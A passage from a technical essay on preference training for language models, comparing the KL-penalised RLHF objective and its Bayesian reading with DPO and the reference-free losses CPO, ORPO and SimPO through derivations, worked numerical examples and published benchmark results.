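J is the average of R over the policy's own responses. Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, it was also part of the task, because they asked people only how positive or vivid a continuation was and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

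When the model was fine-tuned with 5,000 of these judgements, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, so all the judgements together held at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, which is too little to learn English from. The knowledge of English came from GPT-2, which served as the prior and as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate what the prior contributed. But Ziegler and colleagues also varied how far the policy could move from the prior, and found that a larger divergence brought a higher reward and less natural text.

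"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used GPT-2 to generate continuations of 24 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a uniform distribution over these continuations has an entropy of 260 nats. At the illustrative 3 nats per token, the reference model's entropy is 72 nats, so its KL divergence from uniform is 188 nats. In one of the paper's experiments, the target for the policy's KL divergence from the reference model was 8 nats.

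Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so they cannot all have reached the objective's single optimum. To reach a target divergence more reliably, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary in some experiments, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when it was below.

The objective has changed little since. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula. Implementations often apply the penalty to each token, as β times the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log probabilities for that token. These penalties sum to β times the log ratio for the whole response. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead of the supervised fine-tuned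 model.

### Collapse and the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues gave the penalty a more principled defence. They start from the observation that a model trained only to maximise reward collapses onto a single best response. They argue that poor exploration is not the cause, because a model that sampled every possible response equally often would still reach the same optimum. They cite reports of less fluent and less varied output in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

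By itself, this point supports using some regulariser, but an entropy bonus, whose prior is uniform, would also prevent collapse. The second half of their argument supports the pretrained model specifically, because it derives the target from Bayes' rule.

Shift the rewards so that none is above zero, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Then exp(r(y)/β) lies between zero and one, and we can treat it as the probability that response y is acceptable. If p(y) is the probability of y before we know whether it is acceptable, Bayes' rule gives

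P(y | acceptable) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the chance that a random draw from p is acceptable. This is the tilted reference. (Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in the derivation and absorb it into the reward.)

The formula implies that one could, in principle, sample exactly from the optimal policy by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp(r(y)/β). In the three-response example, this would keep about a third of the draws. With a uniform prior, the draws would be random strings, and on the illustrative figures it would take about e^156 of them to produce the first fluent one.

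Korbak and colleagues stress that this view separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. A model can fail because the target is wrong or because training did not get close to it. They also argue that the target matters more than the algorithm. Reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence penalty, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of reward maximisation with the penalty. This is good evidence for training towards a target distribution, but it cannot show that a pretrained prior is better than another prior, because both successful methods use a pretrained one.

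The analogy with Bayesian inference is also imperfect. In ordinary inference, accumulating evidence eventually outweighs the prior. In RLHF, more comparisons make the estimate of r more accurate, but the weight of the reward relative to the prior stays at 1/β, which the developer chose. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

### Two guarantees

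The exact optimum has two properties that make a reference model attractive as a safeguard. First, a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy. Any policy that gave it positive probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference model, which no finite reward could offset.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, though, so the second guarantee does more of the work. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

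log π*(y) − log p(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let R be the difference. Z is an average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, so log Z lies between r_min/β and r_max/β. The right-hand side is the difference of two numbers in that interval. Hence

|log π*(y) − log p(y)| ≤ R/β

After training, no response is more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, or less than exp(−R/β) times as likely. The upper limit also applies to any set of responses. If R = 5 and β = 1, a kind of failure that occurs in one of every million responses from the reference model can occur in at most 148 of every million after training, however inaccurate the reward model's scores for it are. With β = 0.1, the limit is e^50 times the original rate, which is too high to constrain how often the failure occurs.

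The limit applies to the whole response, so if R/β is 20, the log probability of a 500-token response can move by only 0.04 nats per token on average.

The same inequality holds for a uniform prior, but there it is a concern. Every 20-token string has a prior probability of e^−216. If R/β is 10, no string can have a probability above e^−206, so all e^60 fluent responses together have a probability of at most e^−146.

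Both properties hold for the exact optimum, which training may not reach. The second also requires bounded rewards. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, calls this assumption unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no limit. A developer can bound the reward by clipping it. Without a bound, an unusual string can receive a reward large enough to outweigh any prior probability above zero.

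### How DPO inverts the formula

RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noticed that the formula also runs in the other direction, which is the basis of DPO. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

where π_ref is the reference model. The first term is the implicit reward, and we can compute it from two log probabilities. The second contains the intractable Z, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it cancels in a Bradley–Terry comparison.

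Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. Replacing π* with the policy π that we want to train, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(m), where

m = β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m). Minimising it fits a reward model and a policy at once, because the policy's own log ratios are the reward. Training uses only the recorded pairs and generates no new responses.

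Regrouping the terms shows how the reference model enters:

m = β { log [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] }

The second logarithm is the reference margin. Training usually starts with π = π_ref, where m is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log probability of −50 and the rejected one −45, and training changes these to −48 and −49. The policy's margin is then +1 and the reference margin is −5. With β = 0.1, m is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. The loss depends only on the change in margin, so a pair that the reference model already ranked correctly, and whose margin rose from +5 to +11, would have the same loss.

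DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF if the policy can represent any distribution and there are enough comparisons covering the responses that matter. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), which develops a statistical theory of preference training, calls the first condition unrealistic. If the second fails, DPO is no longer guaranteed to reach that optimum, because its loss depends only on responses in the dataset. If training lowers the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by the same amount, the loss does not change, and the lost probability has to go to other responses, including some that the reference model would almost never write. RLHF penalises such responses when the policy generates them. In a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, *Beyond RLHF* reports a divergence from the reference of 64 nats for DPO and 25 for RLHF.

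### Does the reference model cap improvement?

The barrier of 13.8β applies equally to a brilliant response that the reference model writes once in a million times. Mroueh proves a related limit on the average reward. If rewards under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then

E[r] under π − E[r] under π_ref ≤ √(2σ² KL(π‖π_ref))

No algorithm can exceed this bound. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have a variance σ² of 1 on the reference model's samples. With this scaling and a divergence of 8 nats, the average reward can rise by at most 4 standard deviations.

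*Beyond RLHF* presents the objection as a dilemma. Normally a learner relies less on its regulariser as data accumulate. If the developer keeps β fixed, the policy stays tied to the reference model even when unlimited comparisons have determined the reward exactly. If β shrinks towards zero, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response. In a toy problem with random target and reference distributions, RLHF's error levels off above zero as the data grow, even with the best β for each amount of data. However, the simulated annotators follow the preference model on which the paper builds its own method, so the test measures error against a different target from the one RLHF optimises for.

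One reply is to replace the reference model with the trained policy from time to time, as developers do when they use an earlier checkpoint as the reference. But if the reward stays the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds give π_ref(y) exp(k·r(y)/β), up to normalisation, which is the same result as a single round with β/k. Replacing the reference model therefore removes the protection along with the cap, unless the developer collects new comparisons between rounds and corrects the reward.

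Another reply is to start from a better prior. Korbak (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tends to be more effective than using it only in supervised fine-tuning. A model trained that way should need smaller corrections later.

A third approach is to apply the penalty selectively. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty on each token by how certain the pretrained model was, so the policy is freer to explore where that model was unsure. (The paper's α is the β used here, and its β is a separate setting.) This did better than the standard penalty on addition problems, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't deal with a pretrained model that is confidently wrong. Loosening the penalty is also unusually safe for addition, because a program can check every answer.

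### Mixing the two priors

The choice between a uniform prior and a reference model is not all or nothing. The separate weights that Wang and colleagues put on log p and on entropy already allow priors in between, and adding an entropy bonus to the RLHF objective has the same effect. The policy that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + α H(π)

satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

Raising α flattens the prior towards uniform. In the three-response example with α = β = 1, the plain, helpful and garbled responses get probabilities of 0.432, 0.459 and 0.109. Ordinary RLHF at the same overall temperature (β = 2) gives the garbled response only 0.018.

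*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) arrives at the same family of priors by combining several reference models. It argues that a single reference model offers a narrow range of knowledge and that training may overfit to its quirks. When each reference model has its own share of the KL penalty, the exact optimum uses their weighted geometric mean as the prior. (The paper writes the total penalty as 1/γ, which is β here.) If one of two references is uniform, the geometric mean is the pretrained model's probability raised to a power, as above. A response with zero probability under any one reference still gets zero, so this mixing can favour rare responses but cannot introduce impossible ones.

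*Beyond RLHF* obtains the entropy term from an assumption about annotators instead of adding it by hand. It supposes that there is an ideal language model π° and that people prefer response a to response b with probability

π°(a)^α / [π°(a)^α + π°(b)^α]

where the paper writes γ for α and π* for the ideal model. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is α log π°(y), up to a constant. The aim is to recover π°, so the natural objective is to minimise KL(π‖π°). Substituting r/α for log π° and multiplying by α turns this into maximising E[r] + αH(π), the maximum entropy objective with a uniform prior. Only then does the paper add a KL penalty towards a reference model, because in practice developers start from a fine-tuned one. Setting α to zero gives the RLHF objective, which the paper therefore treats as a limiting case that needs a small correction.

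Its justification for this prior smoothing is partly practical. Flattening gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely wrote, which encourages exploration and keeps the policy from being nearly deterministic just because the reference model was. The other part is a theorem that, with n comparisons, the estimated policy's divergence from the ideal model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, provided that the ideal model is among the candidates, rewards are bounded and the responses in the data cover what the ideal model would write.

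However, the theorem sets β to zero, so it covers only the uniform prior and does not establish whether mixing helps. The paper leaves how a good reference model would improve the result to future work. It also acknowledges that the constants in its bounds depend exponentially on the range of log π°, which is very large for text. In the 20-token illustration, fluent strings and gibberish differ by more than 156 nats, so a bound with a rate of 1/n could require an impractical number of comparisons before it became informative.

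The counting argument suggests how much smoothing text can tolerate. Suppose the reference model gives gibberish a total probability of ε and spreads its probability evenly within the fluent strings and within the gibberish. After flattening, fluent text keeps half the probability only if its reward exceeds that of gibberish by at least

156α − β log(1/ε)

If ε is one in a million, no advantage is needed while α is below about 0.09β. At α = β, the required advantage is 142β, almost as large as with a purely uniform prior. The three-response example does not show this because it contains only one garbled response instead of e^216. The estimate is pessimistic, since a real model concentrates its mistakes on certain strings, but it shows why a modest exponent on a sequence's probability can have a large effect.

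Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their prior in the opposite direction. To improve sample quality, they divided the pretrained model's logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) by a temperature below 1. They used 0.7 for the style tasks, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.43 before renormalising and so makes likely tokens even more likely.

*Beyond RLHF* tested its smoothed objective on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 comparing the models' summaries with human-written ones. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the smoothed version won 73.0% of the comparisons and RLHF won 72.0%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they won 84.0% and 82.0%. The standard deviations over three random seeds were between 0.7 and 1.0 points, so the first difference could easily be noise and the second is only suggestive. The two methods' policies also ended almost equally far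 from the reference model, at 24 to 26 nats. The small amount of smoothing did no harm here, but nearly all of the prior still came from the reference model.

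## The case for training without a reference model: SimPO and ORPO

For each preference pair, the DPO loss needs the log probabilities of both responses under both the policy and the reference model. Within a year, several groups had proposed losses that need only the policy's. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) was designed to save memory and time. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) was also designed to merge two stages of training into one, and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) was designed to make the reward used in training match the probabilities used in generation.

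### What the second model costs

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO needs twice the memory and processing time of ordinary fine-tuning because it stores and runs two models. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, count forward passes, in which a model reads a response and computes the probability of each token. DPO makes four for each pair of responses, and ORPO makes two.

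The actual saving is well below half. Training also includes a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and a frozen model doesn't need one. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. One pair then takes six units of time for the policy and two for the reference model, so dropping the reference model saves about a quarter. Meng, Xia and Chen measured a similar saving in *SimPO* (2024). When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 processors, SimPO took roughly 20% less time than a standard implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory per processor. The memory saving is small partly because a frozen model needs no space for gradients or the optimiser's running averages.

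Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if developers ran the reference model separately from the preference training, although this is not standard practice. The reference model's log probabilities never change, so a developer can compute the two needed for each preference pair in advance, save them and unload the model. This requires only one extra pass over the data, regardless of the number of training epochs.

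Saving memory was also a weak reason for dropping the reference model in CPO's experiments. Xu and colleagues updated only 12 million adapter parameters attached to a 13-billion-parameter model, so the policy and the reference model could in principle have shared all the parameters outside the adapter.

### CPO: DPO with the reference terms cancelled

Xu and colleagues worked on machine translation, where supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate human translations, which are not always the best available. When their base model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, translated into English, its output scored higher than the human version 73% of the time on the automatic metric KIWI-XXL. They wanted a loss that would also teach the model to avoid translations that are good but slightly flawed. For each sentence, they collected translations from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA, scored all three with two automatic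 metrics, and took the highest-scoring as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

To get the loss, they replace DPO's reference model with a uniform prior, so the two reference terms cancel. *InPars+* (2025), which uses CPO in information retrieval, describes the method in the same way. Xu and colleagues then add a supervised term:

L_CPO = −log σ(β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l)) − log π(y_w)

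The first term is the DPO loss with the reference margin set to zero. It falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. CPO and SimPO keep the symbol β from DPO, but because their losses have no reference model, β only scales log probabilities and no longer weights a KL divergence.

The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. Xu and colleagues derive it from a limit on KL(π_w‖π), where π_w is the distribution of preferred responses. This divergence is the average of log π_w − log π over preferred responses. Only log π depends on the policy, so keeping the divergence small means keeping log π(y_w) high. RLHF's penalty instead averages over the policy's own responses.

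Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on about 22,000 pairs. For translation out of English, the average KIWI-XXL score was 82.7 for the original model, 82.1 after DPO, 82.4 after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations alone, and 85.7 after CPO. Into English, the four scores were closer together, at 81.5, 81.4, 82.0 and 82.4. Because they had also used KIWI-XXL to help choose the training pairs, they asked four bilingual people to rate 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6.

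CPO removes the reference model and adds a supervised term at the same time, so its gain over DPO does not show that the reference model hurt performance. Xu and colleagues report that adding the supervised term to DPO also improves it significantly, and that removing either of CPO's two terms makes its results worse.

### ORPO: one stage instead of two

Hong and colleagues noticed that the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before preference training raises the probability of preferred responses but has no term that lowers the probability of rejected ones, which are often similar. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open language model, on only the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons released by Anthropic. The log probabilities of the rejected responses also rose, and sometimes exceeded those of the preferred ones.

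ORPO adds a mild penalty for rejected responses to the supervised stage, so that one run does both jobs. The penalty uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

p(y) = exp((1/|y|) log π(y))

where |y| is the number of tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 has a total probability of 0.05, and its p is the cube root of that, 0.37. The odds are p/(1 − p), and the loss is

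L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. The second term falls as the odds of the preferred response rise relative to those of the rejected one, and λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the supervised term makes up most of the loss.

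Taking the logarithm of the odds shows how close this is to comparing average log probabilities:

log odds(y) = log p(y) − log(1 − p(y))

At p = 0.37, log p is −0.99 and the correction −log(1 − p) is 0.46, so the log odds are −0.53. The correction grows with p, from 0.05 at p = 0.05 to 2.3 at p = 0.9.

Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times as likely to produce the response as not. This would be correct if p were the probability of the whole response, but p is an average over tokens. The three-token response has odds of 0.58 by their definition, although the model produces it only once in 20 attempts.

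Hong and colleagues chose a ratio of odds over a ratio of probabilities to keep the penalty mild. Suppose p is 0.5 for the preferred response, and training continues until the quantity inside σ reaches 2. With log odds, p for the rejected response has to fall to 0.12. With a log probability ratio, it has to fall to 0.07, or to about 0.00002 if the ratio is multiplied by β = 0.2, as in DPO-style losses. They argue that such extreme suppression is dangerous when the model has not yet adapted to the task, because rejected responses contain many good tokens. In their comparison on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses, the log probabilities of rejected responses quickly dropped below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

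The advantage of odds over the plain probability ratio depends on how confident the model is. The ORPO paper's illustration draws both probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, so large values are common. If the preferred response has p = 0.1, the rejected response's p must fall to 0.015 with odds, or 0.014 with the plain ratio (with no factor of β), to reach the same loss, so the two barely differ.

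The gradient gives another view of the correction. A step that reduces the second term changes the parameters in the direction

δ · [∇log p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w)) − ∇log p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))]

where δ = 1/(1 + odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)). The factor δ is close to zero when the preferred response already has much higher odds, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Hong and colleagues write that the denominators amplify the gradient when p is low. The formula implies the opposite, since 1/(1 − p) is 1.1 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.9. ORPO therefore acts most strongly on responses whose tokens the model already finds likely.

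### ORPO's results

The main comparisons used AlpacaEval, in which a version of GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in the first version of AlpacaEval and GPT-4 in the second.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
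| Phi-2 (2.7B), ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B), trained by Meta with RLHF | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B), trained by Meta with RLHF | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7B), ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B), supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | 91.4% | 12.2% |

The Phi-2 rows are the only ones in which Hong and colleagues controlled the training of every model compared. The other rows compare ORPO with published models trained on different data, and its lead over Zephyr is about as large as the uncertainty in each score, roughly one point. When Hong and colleagues tried to train Llama-2 themselves with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, its outputs were too poor to evaluate. They take this as evidence that ORPO learns faster from limited data, but it may also mean that the baseline needed better settings.

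The ORPO paper includes a more systematic comparison on OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, judged by a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters. ORPO beat both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, at every size. Against DPO, its win rate rose with model size, from 41.7% to 49.4% to 70.9% on HH-RLHF and from 48.8% to 50.5% to 57.8% on UltraFeedback. The trend favours ORPO, but it rests on three sizes that were small even in 2024.

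ORPO's answers to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's. With Phi-2, their average cosine similarity (identical answers score 1) was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DPO, and with Llama-2 it was 0.90, compared with 0.89. ORPO's answers to different prompts were less alike than DPO's, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model follows each instruction more closely.

Training in one stage doesn't necessarily take less computation than training in two. Hong and colleagues set ORPO to run for ten passes over the data and, for most models, kept the version with the lowest evaluation loss. They gave DPO three passes after a single pass of supervised fine-tuning. Removing the reference model halves the forward passes per batch, but this saves no computation overall if the model needs several times as many batches. Meng and colleagues found that ORPO works better when it starts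 from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, but this adds back the separate stage that ORPO was meant to remove.

### SimPO: a reward that matches generation

The argument for SimPO is that DPO trains the wrong quantity, because its implicit reward depends on the reference model, which isn't used to generate answers. Meng and colleagues instead use the policy's average log probability per token as the reward. They describe this as approximately the quantity that guides generation, and note that it is a standard way to rank candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the best ones.

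The match is looser when a model samples one token at a time, because sampling never compares the average log-probabilities of complete responses. Meng and colleagues used sampling for one of their two main benchmarks and chose the most probable token at each step for the other. Both methods still depend only on the policy's probabilities.

The loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ)

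The first two terms inside σ are the implicit rewards of the two responses. Dividing by length stops a response from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. It also explains why β is so much larger than in DPO. Meng and colleagues used 2 or 2.5 in their main experiments, but for a response of 200 tokens, β = 2 puts a weight of only 0.01 on the total log probability. The loss has no supervised term.

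The target margin γ increases how far the preferred response must score above the other to reach a given loss. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, its average log probability per token must be 0.8 higher, which makes its typical token about 2.2 times as probable, before the loss falls to log 2, the value that DPO starts from. The loss continues to fall beyond that point, so γ is not a hard limit.

### One pair under each loss

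Consider a preferred response of 20 tokens and a rejected one of 10.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's log probability | −24 | −9 |
| Policy's log probability | −20 | −8 |
| Policy's average per token | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Geometric mean p | 0.368 | 0.449 |
| Log odds | −0.541 | −0.203 |

- **DPO** (β = 0.1): the log ratios are 4 and 1, so the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the loss is 0.55.
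- **CPO** (β = 0.1): the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (−20 + 8) = −1.2, which gives a preference term of 1.46. The supervised term is 20, or 1.0 if an implementation averages it over tokens.
- **ORPO** (λ = 0.1): the difference in log odds is −0.34, which gives 0.88, or 0.09 after multiplying by λ. Adding the supervised term of 1.0 makes the loss 1.09.
- **SimPO** (β = 2, γ = 1.6): the rewards are −2.0 and −1.6, so the quantity inside σ is −0.4 − 1.6 = −2.0 and the loss is 2.13.

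DPO treats this pair as correctly ranked because training has raised the likelihood of the preferred response by more than that of the rejected one. The other three treat it as wrongly ranked because the rejected response is still more likely under the policy. Each loss scales its gradient by a weight that measures how wrong the ranking is, which for this pair is 0.43 under DPO and 0.88 under SimPO.

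Meng and colleagues found that such pairs are common. They trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and examined the training pairs it ranked correctly by implicit reward. In almost half of them, the rejected response had the higher average log probability. SimPO cannot produce this mismatch, because its reward is the average log probability multiplied by a constant. On held-out pairs, SimPO's reward matched the preference labels more often than DPO's.

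DPO's reward uses totals and the likelihood measure uses averages, so some of the disagreement between them may come from length rather than the reference model. The disagreement is also not a mistake by DPO's own standard. In the three-response example, the garbled response had a higher reward than the plain one, but the tilted reference still made it much less likely. The finding counts against DPO only if a preferred response should be more probable than the rejected one.

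### SimPO's benchmark results in 2024

Meng and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two versions. For the Base version, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. For the Instruct version, they started with the developer's instruction-tuned model, used it to generate five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to pick the best and worst.

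The results below are from AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder technical ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer against one from GPT-4 Turbo itself on AlpacaEval 2 and one from an earlier GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score.

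| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, though the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. ORPO and CPO also train without a reference model, but both scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. ORPO also scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard in three settings, while in the Mistral-Instruct setting CPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of any method, 22.6. Much of SimPO's lead must therefore come from features other than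 the lack of a reference model.

Tuning may also explain part of SimPO's advantage. Meng and colleagues stress that earlier papers had tuned their baselines too little, and they searched four learning rates for every method. But their listed ranges also contain twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, compared with three values of β for DPO and four of λ for ORPO. Combined with the learning rates, these give up to 48 candidates for SimPO, 12 for DPO and 16 for ORPO, and a method with more candidates has more chances of a good score.

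The differences narrowed when the data improved. Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the pairs. SimPO's length-controlled score rose to 53.7 and DPO's to 48.2, but their raw win rates were identical at 47.5. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 36.5 and DPO 35.2. Starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B, SimPO scored 72.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 67.8, while on Arena-Hard they scored 59.1 and 58.9 respectively.

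The Gemma model was also tested without an AI judge. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, SimPO training moved it from 36th place to 25th, which made it the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in September 2024. Meng and colleagues did not enter the DPO version, so the votes are evidence that SimPO training helps, but not that it works better than DPO.

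### What each loss uses instead

A method without a reference model still needs something to preserve what the model already knows. In SimPO, much of this preservation comes from starting with the same fine-tuned model that DPO would use as its reference and training it with a low learning rate. In the two Base settings, the learning rates were 33 and 67 times smaller than those for supervised fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues report that the policy's KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small even though the loss does not penalise it.

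The learning rate matters a great deal for some models. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO at several rates and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, it scored 38.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.9 on GSM8K, close to the original model's GSM8K score of 78.5. At 10⁻⁶, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 53.7, but the GSM8K score fell to 57.4. Gemma 2 hardly changed over a similar range, so a rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

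A supervised term offers more direct protection. Adding one to SimPO raised the Llama model's score on a different GSM8K test from 55.7 to 64.1, still below its score of 68.7 before preference training. It also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 53.7 to 41.4. ORPO's supervised term doesn't guarantee protection either. With λ = 1, the log probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell during training, and Mistral did worse at mathematics and reasoning than with λ = 0.1.

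SimPO replaces DPO's reference margin, which varies from pair to pair, with a fixed margin γ. Setting γ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval score from 21.5 to 16.8 in Mistral-Base but only from 32.1 to 30.9 in Mistral-Instruct. As γ increased, SimPO's reward agreed with the preference labels more often, but the quality of the answers first rose and then fell.

| Loss | Supervised term | Length normalisation | Margin | Starting point and learning rate in the original experiments |
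|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes, on preferred responses | No | None | Fine-tuned translation model; one pass over the data, updating only adapter parameters |
| ORPO | Yes, the main part of the loss | Yes, through p | None | Pretrained model; at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Fixed γ, the same for every pair | Fine-tuned or instruction-tuned model; 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |

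## Do reference-free losses assume a uniform prior?

Without their supervised terms, length normalisation and margins, the reference-free methods all use the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own log probability as the implicit reward. This loss is exactly DPO with a uniform prior. SimPO's additions make the match approximate, and ORPO's supervised term replaces the uniform prior with something else. The result also describes only the optimum of the loss, which real preference data rarely determine.

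### The equivalence proof

Liu and colleagues repeat DPO's derivation with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. (They write β for its weight, which is α here.) Solving the uniform-prior policy, π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z, for the reward gives

r(y) = α log π*(y) + α log Z

As in DPO, the term with Z cancels in a Bradley–Terry comparison:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(α log π*(y₁) − α log π*(y₂))

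Replacing π* with a trainable policy π and maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the loss

−log σ(α log π(y_w) − α log π(y_l))

This is the preference term of CPO, or DPO with a reference margin of zero.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the plain loss can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences. Subtracting α log Σ exp(r(y)/α) from any reward r leaves α log π(y), where π is a proper probability distribution. Because the subtracted term is the same for every response, the choice probabilities and the optimal policy don't change. DPO has the same property, so a flexible enough model can fit a set of comparisons equally well with either loss. We therefore cannot tell which prior is better from how accurately a model predicts preferences, since the difference appears only when the model generates text.

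"Uniform" here means uniform over whole responses, as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning when actions have deterministic outcomes. A model that chose each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a 200-token response a log probability 1,082 lower than a 100-token response. Using that model as the reference in DPO would add a large bonus for length, so the loss would no longer be the plain loss.

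### Length normalisation almost fits

Çağatan and Akgün extend the proof to SimPO. In the first version of their paper, they replace α with β/|y|, add the target margin γ, and conclude that SimPO is maximum entropy reinforcement learning with a length-normalised temperature. In a later version, they describe length normalisation and the margin as additions made after the derivation rather than consequences of it.

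The first version makes the substitution after log Z has cancelled. Had the temperature depended on length from the start, the two log Z terms would have had different weights, leaving

β(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|) log Z

If β = 2, the two responses are 200 and 100 tokens long, the cap is 200 tokens and rewards are near zero, then log Z is about 2,164 and the leftover term is about −21.6. SimPO has no such term, which would be far larger in magnitude than a typical γ of 1.6.

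There is a better way to obtain the length-normalised reward, which is to put the length inside the entropy term and maximise

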